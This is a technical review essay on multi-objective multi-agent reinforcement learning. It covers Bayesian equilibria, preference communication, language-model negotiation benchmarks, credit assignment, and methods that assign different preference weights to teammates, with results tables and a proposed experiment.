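The first theorem is false. A Bayesian game assumes a known distribution over the others' preferences, and a small example of one refutes the theorem. Suppose two friends separately book either the seaside village, which scores (10, 0) for sun and museums, or the old city, which scores (0, 10). They get (0, 0) if their bookings differ. Each friend's weight w on sun is private and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

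Suppose each friend books the village when w is above 0.5 and the city otherwise. Neither knows the other's weight, but each expects the other to book the village half the time. Booking the village is then worth 0.5 × 10w = 5w on average, and booking the city is worth 5(1 − w). The village is better exactly when w is above 0.5, so neither friend gains by changing strategy, and the two strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

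The proof in the appendix is right that an agent's belief about the others' weights is the uniform distribution. Its error is to conclude that the agent's expected utility does not exist because the agent cannot determine the others' actions from its own information. We can calculate an expectation without knowing which case will occur, as long as the others' actions are a well-behaved function of their own types, a condition that Li and colleagues include in their definition of a strategy.

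The first theorem also contradicts the third. Suppose each agent observes a randomly drawn weight vector and adopts it as its own weights. If the draws are independent and uniform, this is the situation in the first theorem. It also meets the third theorem's condition on weights, which guarantees an equilibrium.

Knowing the other agents' preferences can still be very useful. In the booking example, the equilibrium above gives each friend an average utility of 3.75, because their bookings differ half the time. Always booking the village is also an equilibrium, and gives each friend an average of 5. If the friends could see both weights and always booked the place with the higher total utility, each would average about 6.67.

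### A critic that sees everyone's preferences

Li and colleagues' method does not depend on the first theorem. It uses two kinds of neural network. Each agent has an *actor*, which chooses its actions. A *critic*, needed only during training, estimates the value vector each agent can expect, and the actors use these estimates to improve.

The critic receives every agent's observation, action and preference weights, and turns each agent's data into a list of 128 numbers. It then uses *attention* to calculate how much each agent's data should influence the estimates for every other agent. If one robot's preference for saving energy affects whether another can catch a target, the critic can learn to give that preference more influence. The critic outputs one estimate per objective for each agent, and each actor adjusts its policy to raise the sum of its agent's estimates, weighted by that agent's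 preferences.

After training, each agent acts only on its own observations, which also determine its weights, so the agents do not have to communicate. But the critic needs every agent's weights during training, so preferences are private only afterwards. The method would not suit agents that refuse to disclose their weights to the trainer.

The researchers tested the method in nine simulated environments, with ten training runs in each. Each agent's weights were a linear function of its observations. The table shows the agents' average utility under the full method and two variants. In one variant, agents learn from their own observations and weights alone. In the other, every actor sees all the weights, even after training.

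| Environment | Own weights only | All weights visible | Attention critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 161.0 | 255.9 | 528.1 |
| Escort | 290.0 | 569.9 | 613.8 |
| Surround | 225.7 | 436.1 | 615.7 |
| Mountain Walker | −102.4 | −31.4 | −25.8 |
| Adversary | −160.8 | −64.5 | −26.9 |
| Push | −216.6 | −40.6 | −21.1 |
| Reference | −109.1 | −67.7 | −51.1 |
| Spread | −130.7 | −128.3 | −53.8 |
| Tag | −145.2 | −57.8 | −15.0 |

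In all nine environments, the attention critic also beat the three other tested methods on this measure. It came first in six environments on *hypervolume*, which measures the quality and variety of the attainable trade-offs.

Li and colleagues take the poor results of agents given only their own weights as support for their first theorem. But the weights in these experiments depend on observations, and under their third theorem an equilibrium exists in that case. They also did not measure how much any agent could gain by deviating, so the results do not show whether the agents reached an equilibrium.

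The results suggest that information about preferences helps during training. They show less clearly how much the attention mechanism contributes, because no variant combined attention with a critic that lacked the other agents' preference weights.

The paper also does not say that the agents shared a reward vector in any of the nine environments, and in its formal model each agent has its own. The agents certainly did not share one in Push, Tag and Adversary, because some are opponents and each tries to save its own energy. Mountain Walker looks closest to a shared-reward problem, because its agents carry a package together and want to move it quickly without shaking it. In Spread, the agents share the objective of reducing total energy use, but each also has an objective based on its own distance to a landmark.

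### Announcing actions instead of preferences

Agents can coordinate without revealing their utility functions by announcing what they will do. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) studies this in games where two agents share a reward vector and value it differently. One agent leads by making an announcement and the other follows, and they swap roles after each round.

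| Protocol | What the leader announces | How the agents learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative action | Its next action | Each uses the same policy for leading and following |
| Self-interested action | Its next action | Each learns one policy for leading and a response to every possible announcement |
| Cooperative policy | The probabilities of all its actions | Each uses the same policy for leading and following |
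| Hierarchical | Nothing, or a message under one of the other protocols | Each also learns when to make announcements |

A leader has to play the action it announces, so it cannot lie about that action. The agents do not report their weights, but the others can still infer something about the leader's preferences from its announcement.

The agents played five games under SER. As before, agent 1's utility was the sum of the squares of the two rewards, and agent 2's was their product. The game in which agents pick 0, 1 or 2 has no Nash equilibrium, and neither does the same game without the option 1. A third game has one equilibrium, and the last two have several in which neither agent randomises. The largest game is the earlier one with actions L, M and R, but with some rewards changed so that all three diagonal cells are exact equilibria. The researchers ran 100 trials of 5,000 rounds for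 each experiment.

The cooperative protocols moderately sped up learning in the games with equilibria. In the games without equilibria, the agents deviated less from the balanced result (2, 2), which is agent 2's favourite.

Under the self-interested protocol, the agents cycled between leading and following. In the two games with several equilibria, whichever agent led chose the equilibrium, and agent 1 chose the one with rewards (4, 1) while agent 2 chose the one with (3, 2). The rewards average (3.5, 1.5) over the cycle, which is worth 14.5 to agent 1 and 5.25 to agent 2. Röpke and colleagues call this a *cyclic Nash equilibrium*, because neither agent gains by switching to another sequence of policies.

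Like other forms of turn-taking, this can miss a compromise such as the Town. It can also lead to bad equilibria. In the largest game, self-interested agents reached the equilibrium with rewards (1.5, 3) more often than agents without communication, although both would have preferred (3, 2). Röpke and colleagues suggest that agents that learn a separate outcome for each leader have two chances to learn a bad one.

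Cycles also appeared under the hierarchical protocol, even when the messages were cooperative. In some trials, one agent learned to always announce its action and play one equilibrium, while the other never announced and played the other equilibrium. In other trials, the agents stuck with whichever protocol had worked best early on. In the games without equilibria, when messages were self-interested, agent 1 eventually made announcements about 80% of the time and agent 2 about 20%. Agent 2 can already get (2, 2) without announcing, so announcing can only put that result at risk.

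### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Agents can also estimate one another's preferences by observing their choices. Each choice narrows the range of possible weights, as each comparison did in the search for stable coalitions. An observer generally needs to see more choices when there are more than two objectives.

Agents still have an incentive to mislead when their weights are estimated in this way. If the team averages estimated weights, the agent at 0.2 can act for a while as if its weight were 0. It may lose more by doing this than by making a false report, because its misleading actions also affect the rewards it receives. Röpke and colleagues also note earlier work which found that when agents model how their opponents learn, this can drastically change the course of learning.

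A mediator can ask the parties directly about their private preferences. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) studies negotiations in which the value of one issue depends on what the parties decide about another. For example, Ana might care about the hotel's distance from the beach only if the weather is good. The mediator asks different types of questions and uses a graph of the connections between issues to search for agreements that neither party can improve on without hurting the other.

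### Language models that negotiate

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies how language models negotiate supply-chain deals in ordinary sentences when the parties have private information. Its benchmark is a Bayesian equilibrium in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever both can gain from trade. The experiment compares the models with this benchmark on how often they agree, how many rounds they take, and how much of the possible gain they achieve, before and after accounting for the cost of delay.

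In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), pairs of language models negotiate three contracts each in environments with no randomness, a little, or a lot. Without randomness, the researchers could list every possible contract and find the frontier, the contracts that no other contract improves on for both parties. The average results of several pairs were on or close to this frontier. The other environments require more complicated contracts because the parties may want their duties to depend on what happens.

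Results were much less efficient in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), where language models acted as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. A deal counts as efficient if the two sides' gains add up to within about 5% of the largest possible total. The study also tests whether the gains are reasonably balanced, which for a fully efficient deal means that each side gets at least about 28% of the total.

The models usually reached an agreement easily, but Claude's deals were efficient only 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's only 14.5%. Claude's efficient deals were often lopsided, so the two models reached deals that were both efficient and balanced at nearly the same rate, a little over 8%. The rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of the agreements' quality. Buyers and sellers also want the price to move in opposite directions, whereas Ana and Ben both want a cheaper holiday and disagree only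 about how much that matters.

A closer match is *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), which repeats an earlier experiment in which several parties negotiate one deal and each scores it differently. The reproduction used eight language models, all now old, released between July 2023 and December 2024, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, as well as GPT-4o mini.

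The study adds a test of whether another deal would have been better for at least one party and no worse for the rest. This test uses the parties' scores, so it is stricter than Pareto dominance on shared objectives. In the holiday example, it would rule out the Hut.

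## Giving teammates different preferences on purpose

So far, an agent's preference weights have described what it, or the person it acts for, wants. Engineers can also assign weights as a training device. Suppose the delivery firm has one owner, who weights speed and safety equally. The owner might train agent 1 with most of the weight on speed and agent 2 with most of it on safety because the firm does better that way, and would switch to other weights if they worked better. Ana's software agent can't switch weights like this, because a holiday that suits the new weights may not suit Ana.

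When the agents' weights are assigned, the only goal is to make w₀·V as high as possible, where w₀ is the owner's weights. If the weights are instead the agents' real preferences, each agent judges the result by its own wᵢ·V and may deviate if that would raise it.

The choice of weights cannot raise the best result a team can reach, because no joint policy is worth more to the owner than the one that maximises w₀·V. If every agent had the weights w₀, that policy would be an equilibrium. Different weights can therefore help only because learning agents often fail to find that policy.

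### Division of labour

Suppose two identical agents each choose between delivering parcels and inspecting vans.

| Jobs chosen | Shared vector (speed, safety) | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both deliver | (6, 0) | 3 |
| One delivers, one inspects | (5, 5) | 5 |
| Both inspect | (0, 6) | 3 |

If both agents have the owner's weights, they want to split the jobs, but they have two equally good ways to do it. If each picks at random, they choose the same job half the time and the owner gets 4 on average.

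Suppose the owner gives agent 1 a weight of 0.9 on speed and agent 2 a weight of 0.9 on safety. Agent 1 always delivers, because delivering gets it 5.4 rather than 5 if agent 2 delivers, and 5 rather than 0.6 if agent 2 inspects. By symmetry, agent 2 always inspects, so the owner gets 5. If both agents had a weight of 0.9 on speed, both would deliver.

Assigning different weights can also do harm. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, agents that weigh speed and safety equally cooperate, and this owner gets 3. If the owner gives them opposite weights of 0.6 and 0.4, both defect and the owner gets 1.

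In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) work out when a team of specialists can earn more than a team whose members all behave alike. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. Suppose two agents have two tasks, each task's score is the highest effort either agent puts into it, and the team earns the lower score. The team earns 0.5 if both agents split their effort evenly, and 1 if each specialises in a different task. But if a task's score is the agents' average effort, the team earns 0.5 either way.

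More generally, they prove that specialists earn more if a task's score rises when the same total effort comes from fewer agents. The exception is when identical agents do best by all working on a single task. If scores instead rise as agents share the effort more evenly, specialists have no advantage.

These results concern agents' behavior, which can differ even when their preferences are identical. In Amir and colleagues' simulations, the advantage of giving agents separate policies disappeared as their observations became richer, because agents with the same neural network can act differently when they observe different things. Different preferences are one way to get specialists when training would otherwise leave the agents too similar.

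### Credit assignment

A shared reward doesn't show which agent earned it. Working this out is called *credit assignment*. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) point out in *MO-MIX* that an agent with a bad policy may get high rewards because its teammates do well, which can lead to "lazy agents".

Suppose each of ten agents independently takes a good or a bad action with equal probability. A good action adds 1 to the team's score, and a bad one subtracts 1. An agent that switches from bad to good raises the score by 2, but its nine teammates' actions make the score vary with a standard deviation of 3. The agent therefore needs about nine times as many trials to detect the effect of its action as it would with one teammate.

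An engineer can reduce this noise by giving each agent more weight on the objectives it influences and less on those its teammates determine. If agent 1 is the only one that inspects vans, a weight of 0.9 on safety keeps most of the variation in the others' delivery speed out of its reward.

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), each agent divides its weight among its own reward, its team's and the whole system's. Groups whose agents gave all their weight to the system's reward missed some of the benefits of specialisation that arose when agents gave some weight to themselves or their teams. The problem tended to be worse when more agents shared a reward, as we would expect if credit assignment was part of the cause.

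### Mixing a personal reward into a shared task

An early study of preferences within a shared task is Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating case is a musical ensemble whose members have their own tastes but must please one audience. Agent k learns from the mixture

(1 − αₖ)Rₖ + αₖRₑ,

where Rₑ is the shared task reward and Rₖ is a personal reward for behaving in the way the agent prefers. The researchers infer Rₖ from recordings of the preferred behaviour. An agent with α = 1 is completely selfless.

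For games with a single step, they derive when the joint action with the highest task reward is an equilibrium. Suppose an agent could deviate from it and gain g in personal reward while reducing the task reward by c. The agent has no reason to do so if αc > (1 − α)g, which gives

α > g/(g + c).

For example, if deviating would give the agent 2 more and lower the task reward by 3, α must be above 0.4. When the condition holds for every agent and every deviation, the best joint action is an equilibrium. Agents can therefore be somewhat selfish without making it unstable, although the game may have other, worse equilibria.

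This analysis implies that selfishness is harmless at best, but in the experiments it helped. In one task, four predators chase a prey on a 10 × 10 grid and must surround it on all four sides. The team receives 1 if it catches the prey within 100 steps and −1 if it doesn't, with no reward along the way. In the other task, four agents each play one of 12 notes at a time and must produce a varied sequence of valid chords. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations are valid.

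The researchers tried 23 combinations of preferences in each task, with eight runs per configuration, and found that some selfishness often worked better than none. They then searched for the best mixture for a given set of preferences.

| Task | Best α found for the four agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predators | 0.15, 0.09, 0.19, 0.35 | 17.68 steps to catch the prey, more than twice as good as the strongest baseline |
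| Chords | 0.98, 0.69, 0.95, 0.49 | More than three times better than selfless agents |

The predators put between 65% and 91% of their weight on their personal rewards, but this is less selfish than it sounds because three of the four preferred policies in this task are known methods for catching the prey. A preference for one of these methods is largely a hint about how to do the task, since its reward guides an agent at every step, while the task reward arrives only at the end.

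That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four preferences was for acting at random. Teams with this preference did worse overall but still did better with an intermediate α than with α = 1. Durugkar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the improvement.

The search also scored each mixture by a single training run and kept the best of about 30, which exaggerates the benefit somewhat but probably doesn't explain a twofold or threefold improvement.

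Although the musicians' preferences are meant to be their own, the study scores every mixture by the task reward alone. The mixture that most pleased the audience would rank first even if it made all four musicians miserable.

### Hypervolume and expected utility

Later studies usually train a set of joint policies, one for each of many possible team preferences, and score the whole set. With two objectives, *hypervolume* is the area of the region of value vectors that beat a fixed reference point on both objectives and that some policy in the set matches or beats on both. For the earlier vectors A = (10, 0), B = (7, 6) and C = (0, 9), with the reference point at (−1, −1), the hypervolume is 62, but it would be 20 without B.

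The score depends on the reference point. If we move it to (0, 0), the hypervolume is 42 and comes entirely from B, because A and C each score zero on one objective. A given percentage difference in hypervolume therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in utility.

*Expected utility* is easier to interpret. We draw team weights at random, choose the best policy in the set for those weights, and average the resulting utilities. If every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the set of A, B and C has an expected utility of 7.45.

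Neither measure can be used to test whether agents with different preferences can work together, because both allow a separate policy for each preference. If agents with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the first objective could each use their preferred policy, they would get 7.2 from C and 8.0 from A, an average of 7.6. As teammates they have to share one joint policy, and their highest possible average is 6.5, from B. A set of policies with high expected utility can serve agents with many different preferences one at a time, but we can't tell from its expected utility how well it serves several of them at once.

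### Learning weights that help the team

Most methods for shared reward vectors give every agent the same preference weights. Hu and colleagues do this in MO-MIX, and Callaghan, Mason and Mannion (2025), in *MOMA-AC*, train one network that produces policies for all the agents from a single set of weights. Xia and Herrmann instead let each agent learn weights of its own, while the team's weights w₀ stay fixed. Their training procedure repeats four steps:

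1. A critic predicts the team's future reward separately for each objective. It sees all the agents' observations and actions, and the agents' weights play no part in its training.
2. The algorithm estimates each agent's contribution. It samples eight other actions the agent might have taken, holds its teammates' actions fixed, and averages the critic's predictions. It then subtracts this average from the prediction for the actual action. The result is the agent's *counterfactual credit*, one number per objective.
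3. The algorithm multiplies each agent's credits by that agent's own weights and adds them up. If the total is positive, it makes the action more likely in future, and if it is negative, less likely.
4. The updated agents act again, and the algorithm recalculates their credits, this time using w₀. It works out how slightly different individual weights would have changed the update in step 3, and whether that would have been better for the team. It then adjusts the weights accordingly.

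The derivative in step 4 is called a *meta-gradient* because it measures how the weights affect the learning process. To save computation, the researchers consider only the most recent update, which leaves out effects that take longer to appear.

Suppose the critic predicts (8, 5) for speed and safety after agent 1's actual action, and (6, 6) on average for its alternatives. The agent's credit is then (2, −1). With the owner's equal weights, the total is 0.5, so the action becomes a little more likely. If agent 1 weighs speed at 0.7, the total is 1.1 and the increase is larger. At 0.3, the total is −0.1 and the action becomes slightly less likely.

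Keeping separate credits matters only if the agents' weights can differ from the team's. If every agent uses the team's weights, w₀, the weighted total equals the credit from combining the objectives into a single reward at the start, apart from errors in the critic's predictions.

In the static version of the method, each agent has one set of weights, which changes only during training. In the dynamic version, a small network computes an agent's weights at every step based on what the agent has observed so far, and the agent uses them when choosing its action.

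### Results on four tasks

Xia and Herrmann tested the method on simulated agents that move around a plane. In Spread, three agents cover three landmarks without colliding. In Formation, the agents space themselves evenly on a circle, and in Line they do the same along a line. In Reference, two agents each know only the other's destination and have to communicate. The objectives are to complete the task and to save energy, and the team receives the average of its members' reward vectors.

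The closest comparison is with MO-COMA, which uses the same counterfactual credits but doesn't learn individual weights. The researchers also compared the method with several versions of PPO, a standard learning algorithm. They trained most methods for 21 team preferences, with about 238,000 steps per preference, and repeated the training three times. The table gives the mean hypervolume and its standard deviation.

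| Task | Best PPO version | MO-COMA | Static weights | Dynamic weights | Dynamic over MO-COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1512 ± 19 | 1570 ± 9 | 1581 ± 30 | 1595 ± 20 | 1.6% |
| Formation | 1975 ± 40 | 2179 ± 23 | 2187 ± 8 | 2196 ± 16 | 0.8% |
| Line | 1697 ± 14 | 1959 ± 26 | 1957 ± 22 | 1966 ± 24 | 0.4% |
| Reference | 2413 ± 37 | 2567 ± 22 | 2587 ± 28 | 2587 ± 28 | 0.8% |

The dynamic version has the highest mean in all four tasks, but its lead over MO-COMA is small. In Formation, Line and Reference, the lead is at most about one standard error of the difference. In Spread it is about 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but far from conclusive with three runs per method. In expected utility, the lead is only 0.2% to 0.7%.

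MO-COMA beats the best PPO version by 4% to 15%. Counterfactual credit may explain much of this gap, although the two methods also use different networks and training settings. So in these tasks, individual weights add little once the agents can estimate their own contributions well.

Xia and Herrmann suggest that learned weights help most when agents have to keep adjusting to one another, as in Spread. In example runs on Line, the agents' weights all start close to the team's weights and then drift in different directions. In Spread, the dynamic weights vary between agents and from step to step. But they could not measure how these changes relate to the agents' roles, because the tasks have no clearly separate roles. They also note that they tested only two objectives and small teams.

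### Rewarding differences between teammates

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) encourages teammates to weigh the objectives differently. Its example is two self-driving cars at a junction without traffic lights. If both prioritize efficiency, they may crash, and if both prioritize safety, they may both wait. It would be better if one tended to go and the other to yield.

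In PCMA, the team's goal is a single number, such as a reward for winning. Each agent i also has its own vector of guiding rewards, and learns to increase the team's reward plus the sum of its guiding rewards weighted by wᵢ. A *planner* draws each agent's weights at random from a distribution that depends on what the agent observes. The planner learns from the team's reward and gets a bonus when the agents' weights differ.

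The theoretical argument concerns one small learning step. For each agent i and each guiding objective, let the corresponding entry of bᵢ measure how much a small change in the agent's policy towards that objective also helps the team. A step of size η then improves the team's result by approximately

η × (the improvement from following the team's reward directly + Σᵢ wᵢ·bᵢ).

With N agents, we can split the last sum into

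N w̄·b̄ + Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)·(bᵢ − b̄),

where w̄ and b̄ are averages over the agents. If all agents have the same weights, the second part is zero. It is positive when agents tend to put extra weight on the objectives through which they help the team more than their teammates do.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each choose a number. The team does best if agent 1 chooses 1/2 and agent 2 chooses −1/2. Each agent also has one guiding reward for being near 1 and another for being near −1. Both agents start at 0, with b₁ = (1/2, −1/2) and b₂ = (−1/2, 1/2).

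| Weights of agents 1 and 2 | Σᵢ wᵢ·bᵢ at the start | Where the agents settle | Team's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1/4 and −1/4 | −1.5625 |
| (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4) | 1/2 | 1/2 and −1/2 | −1.5 |
| (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4) | −1/2 | 0 and 0 | −1.75 |

The agents' weights differ by the same amount in the last two rows, but only the first of these assignments helps. In the last row, the guiding rewards exactly cancel the team's reward at the start, so the agents never move.

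The agents would also reach 1/2 and −1/2 without the guiding rewards, because the team's reward alone leads them there. The right weights speed this up by roughly doubling the improvement from the first small step. In general, assigned weights can help a team find its best joint policy but cannot create a better one.

The theorem's main condition is that each agent's weights differ from the average in a direction that matches its relative contribution. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since weights that differ in this way are almost certain to help. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer diverse weights in general. For a single small step, each agent should put all its weight on the objective with the largest entry in its bᵢ, and if that objective is the same for every agent, identical weights are best.

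A second theorem shows that if the weights change slowly, learning agents stay close to the equilibrium for their current weights. It assumes that the agents start near an equilibrium and that each update moves them closer.

### What the PCMA experiments compare

Wang and colleagues tested PCMA against three established methods on eight tasks, with three training runs each. Six of the tasks have a success rate, which the table gives with standard deviations in brackets.

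| Task | Best other method | PCMA |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Spread | 80% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Safe Predator-Prey | 91% (5) | 96% (2) |
| Catch, with drones | 87% (12) | 94% (3) |
| StarCraft 3m | 97% (5) | 97% (5) |
| StarCraft 2s3z | 97% (5) | 100% (0) |
| StarCraft 8m | 80% (16) | 87% (5) |

The clearest gain is in Cooperative Spread, where two agents have to cover two landmarks. Each agent gets one guiding reward for being close to landmark 1 and another for being close to landmark 2. PCMA learns to give one agent more weight on the first landmark and the other more weight on the second, so they go to different landmarks. The researchers also tried random weights and identical weights for both agents. Random differences alone did not produce PCMA's advantage, so the researchers conclude that it comes from coordinating the weights. A moderate diversity bonus sped up early learning, but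 a large one slowed it.

The other methods weight all guiding rewards equally, which is a serious handicap in this task. An agent's straight-line distances to the two landmarks add up to the same total anywhere on the line between them, so the guiding rewards give it no reason to go all the way to either. Part of PCMA's gain may therefore come from correcting this poor weighting.

The agents also don't share a reward vector, because each agent's guiding rewards depend on its own position. A team like this can benefit from specialisation because each agent is rewarded for its own part of the work, which isn't true of Ana and Ben.

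In a traffic simulation, the researchers set the initial preferences by hand. Cars from the north and east start with weights of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, and cars from the south and west start with the reverse. This version uses a different learning algorithm and adjusts the weights during training. In the cooperative setting, 69.6% of the cars completed their route, compared with 68.6% under the underlying algorithm alone, but this difference is within the reported spread.

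In a competitive setting, the researchers added a term to keep the two groups' weights apart. The share of cars that collided fell from 32.1% to 23.3%, but the number of cars completing their route per hour also fell, from 1,674 to 1,192. An owner could prefer either result, depending on w₀. The published results pool all the cars, so we can't tell whether either group did well as measured by its own weights.

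### A population of specialists

In *Pareto-Guided Exploration for Multi-Objective Multiagent Learning*, Dixit and Tumer (2026) place their work in the class with a shared reward vector and individual utilities, which includes Ana and Ben. Their method, MAPLE, trains several policies, each with its own preference weights, and creates random variants of them. It combines these policies into teams and finds the teams whose value vectors no other team dominates. It stores the members of those teams in an archive, from which it can build new teams.

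The archive can save a policy that does poorly by its own weights but is useful in a team. In the main test, agents collect two resources. Nectar is worth a lot but takes several agents to collect, while a single agent can collect sap, which is worth less. A policy that always waits for help with the nectar may look bad until it is teamed with others that do the same.

Over ten runs, MAPLE reached a hypervolume of 0.63 ± 0.042, compared with 0.61 ± 0.044 for the next-best method, MO-AIM. The difference is about one standard error. Dixit and Tumer say that MAPLE has the lowest *sparsity*, a measure of the gaps between solutions, but they report 0.018 for MAPLE and 0.010 for MOMAPPO, a multi-objective version of PPO.

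MAPLE gives agents individual preferences during training but ignores them when selecting teams. A policy trained with most of the weight on sap can stay in the archive because it helps a team collect nectar. That is sensible if the preferences are only a way to produce varied behaviour. If they were the agents' real interests, we would also want to know how each agent values its team's result and whether it would rather act differently, neither of which hypervolume measures.

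### The missing experiment

These studies give some reason to think that agents with different weights can learn to work well together, at least when a trainer can adjust the weights or choose the teams. We can't infer that agents with fixed, conflicting interests would do the same, because a trainer changes an agent's weights when they hurt the team, which removes the conflict we want to study.

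Earlier experiments have trained several learning agents with different preferences, but the agents shared the full reward vector only in experiments that used small payoff tables. In larger environments, such as the one Li and colleagues used, the agents apparently did not share the whole vector.

The missing experiment would give several learning agents the same reward vector in a task with many steps, fix different weights for each agent before training, and judge the result by those weights. Xia and Herrmann's method needs only two changes to do this. Dropping step 4 would keep the weights fixed. Giving each agent its own policy network would prevent an update for one agent's preferences from changing the others' behaviour, which can happen in their method because the agents share a network. Each agent would then learn to increase its own wᵢ·V, using counterfactual credit.

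In Spread, for example, the three agents could put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on covering the landmarks and the rest on saving energy. Researchers could start all three agents with the same weights and gradually move them apart. With 21 possible weights for each of three interchangeable agents, there are 1,771 combinations, so researchers would have to test a sample.

For each combination, researchers should report every agent's utility and compare it with what the agent would get from a team trained on the average weights. They should also retrain one agent at a time, keeping the others' policies fixed, to estimate how much it could gain by deviating. If every agent would be better off under the average weights, the team has failed to meet even the modest standard of avoiding outcomes that are worse for everyone.

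The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of weights. If one joint policy is nearly best for all the agents, they will appear to cooperate however much their weights differ. The experiment should include tasks with steep trade-offs, such as a many-step version of the delivery dilemma where one agent can gain a lot of speed by reducing safety.

It also needs a comparison in which each agent receives its own energy penalty instead of the team's average. In that version, an agent that stays still gets the full benefit of the energy it saves while its teammates do the work. With a shared vector, that benefit is split equally across the team, and so is the penalty for any extra energy its teammates use to cover for it. If agents with the same weights cooperate better in the shared version, the difference would be direct evidence of how much sharing the reward vector helps.
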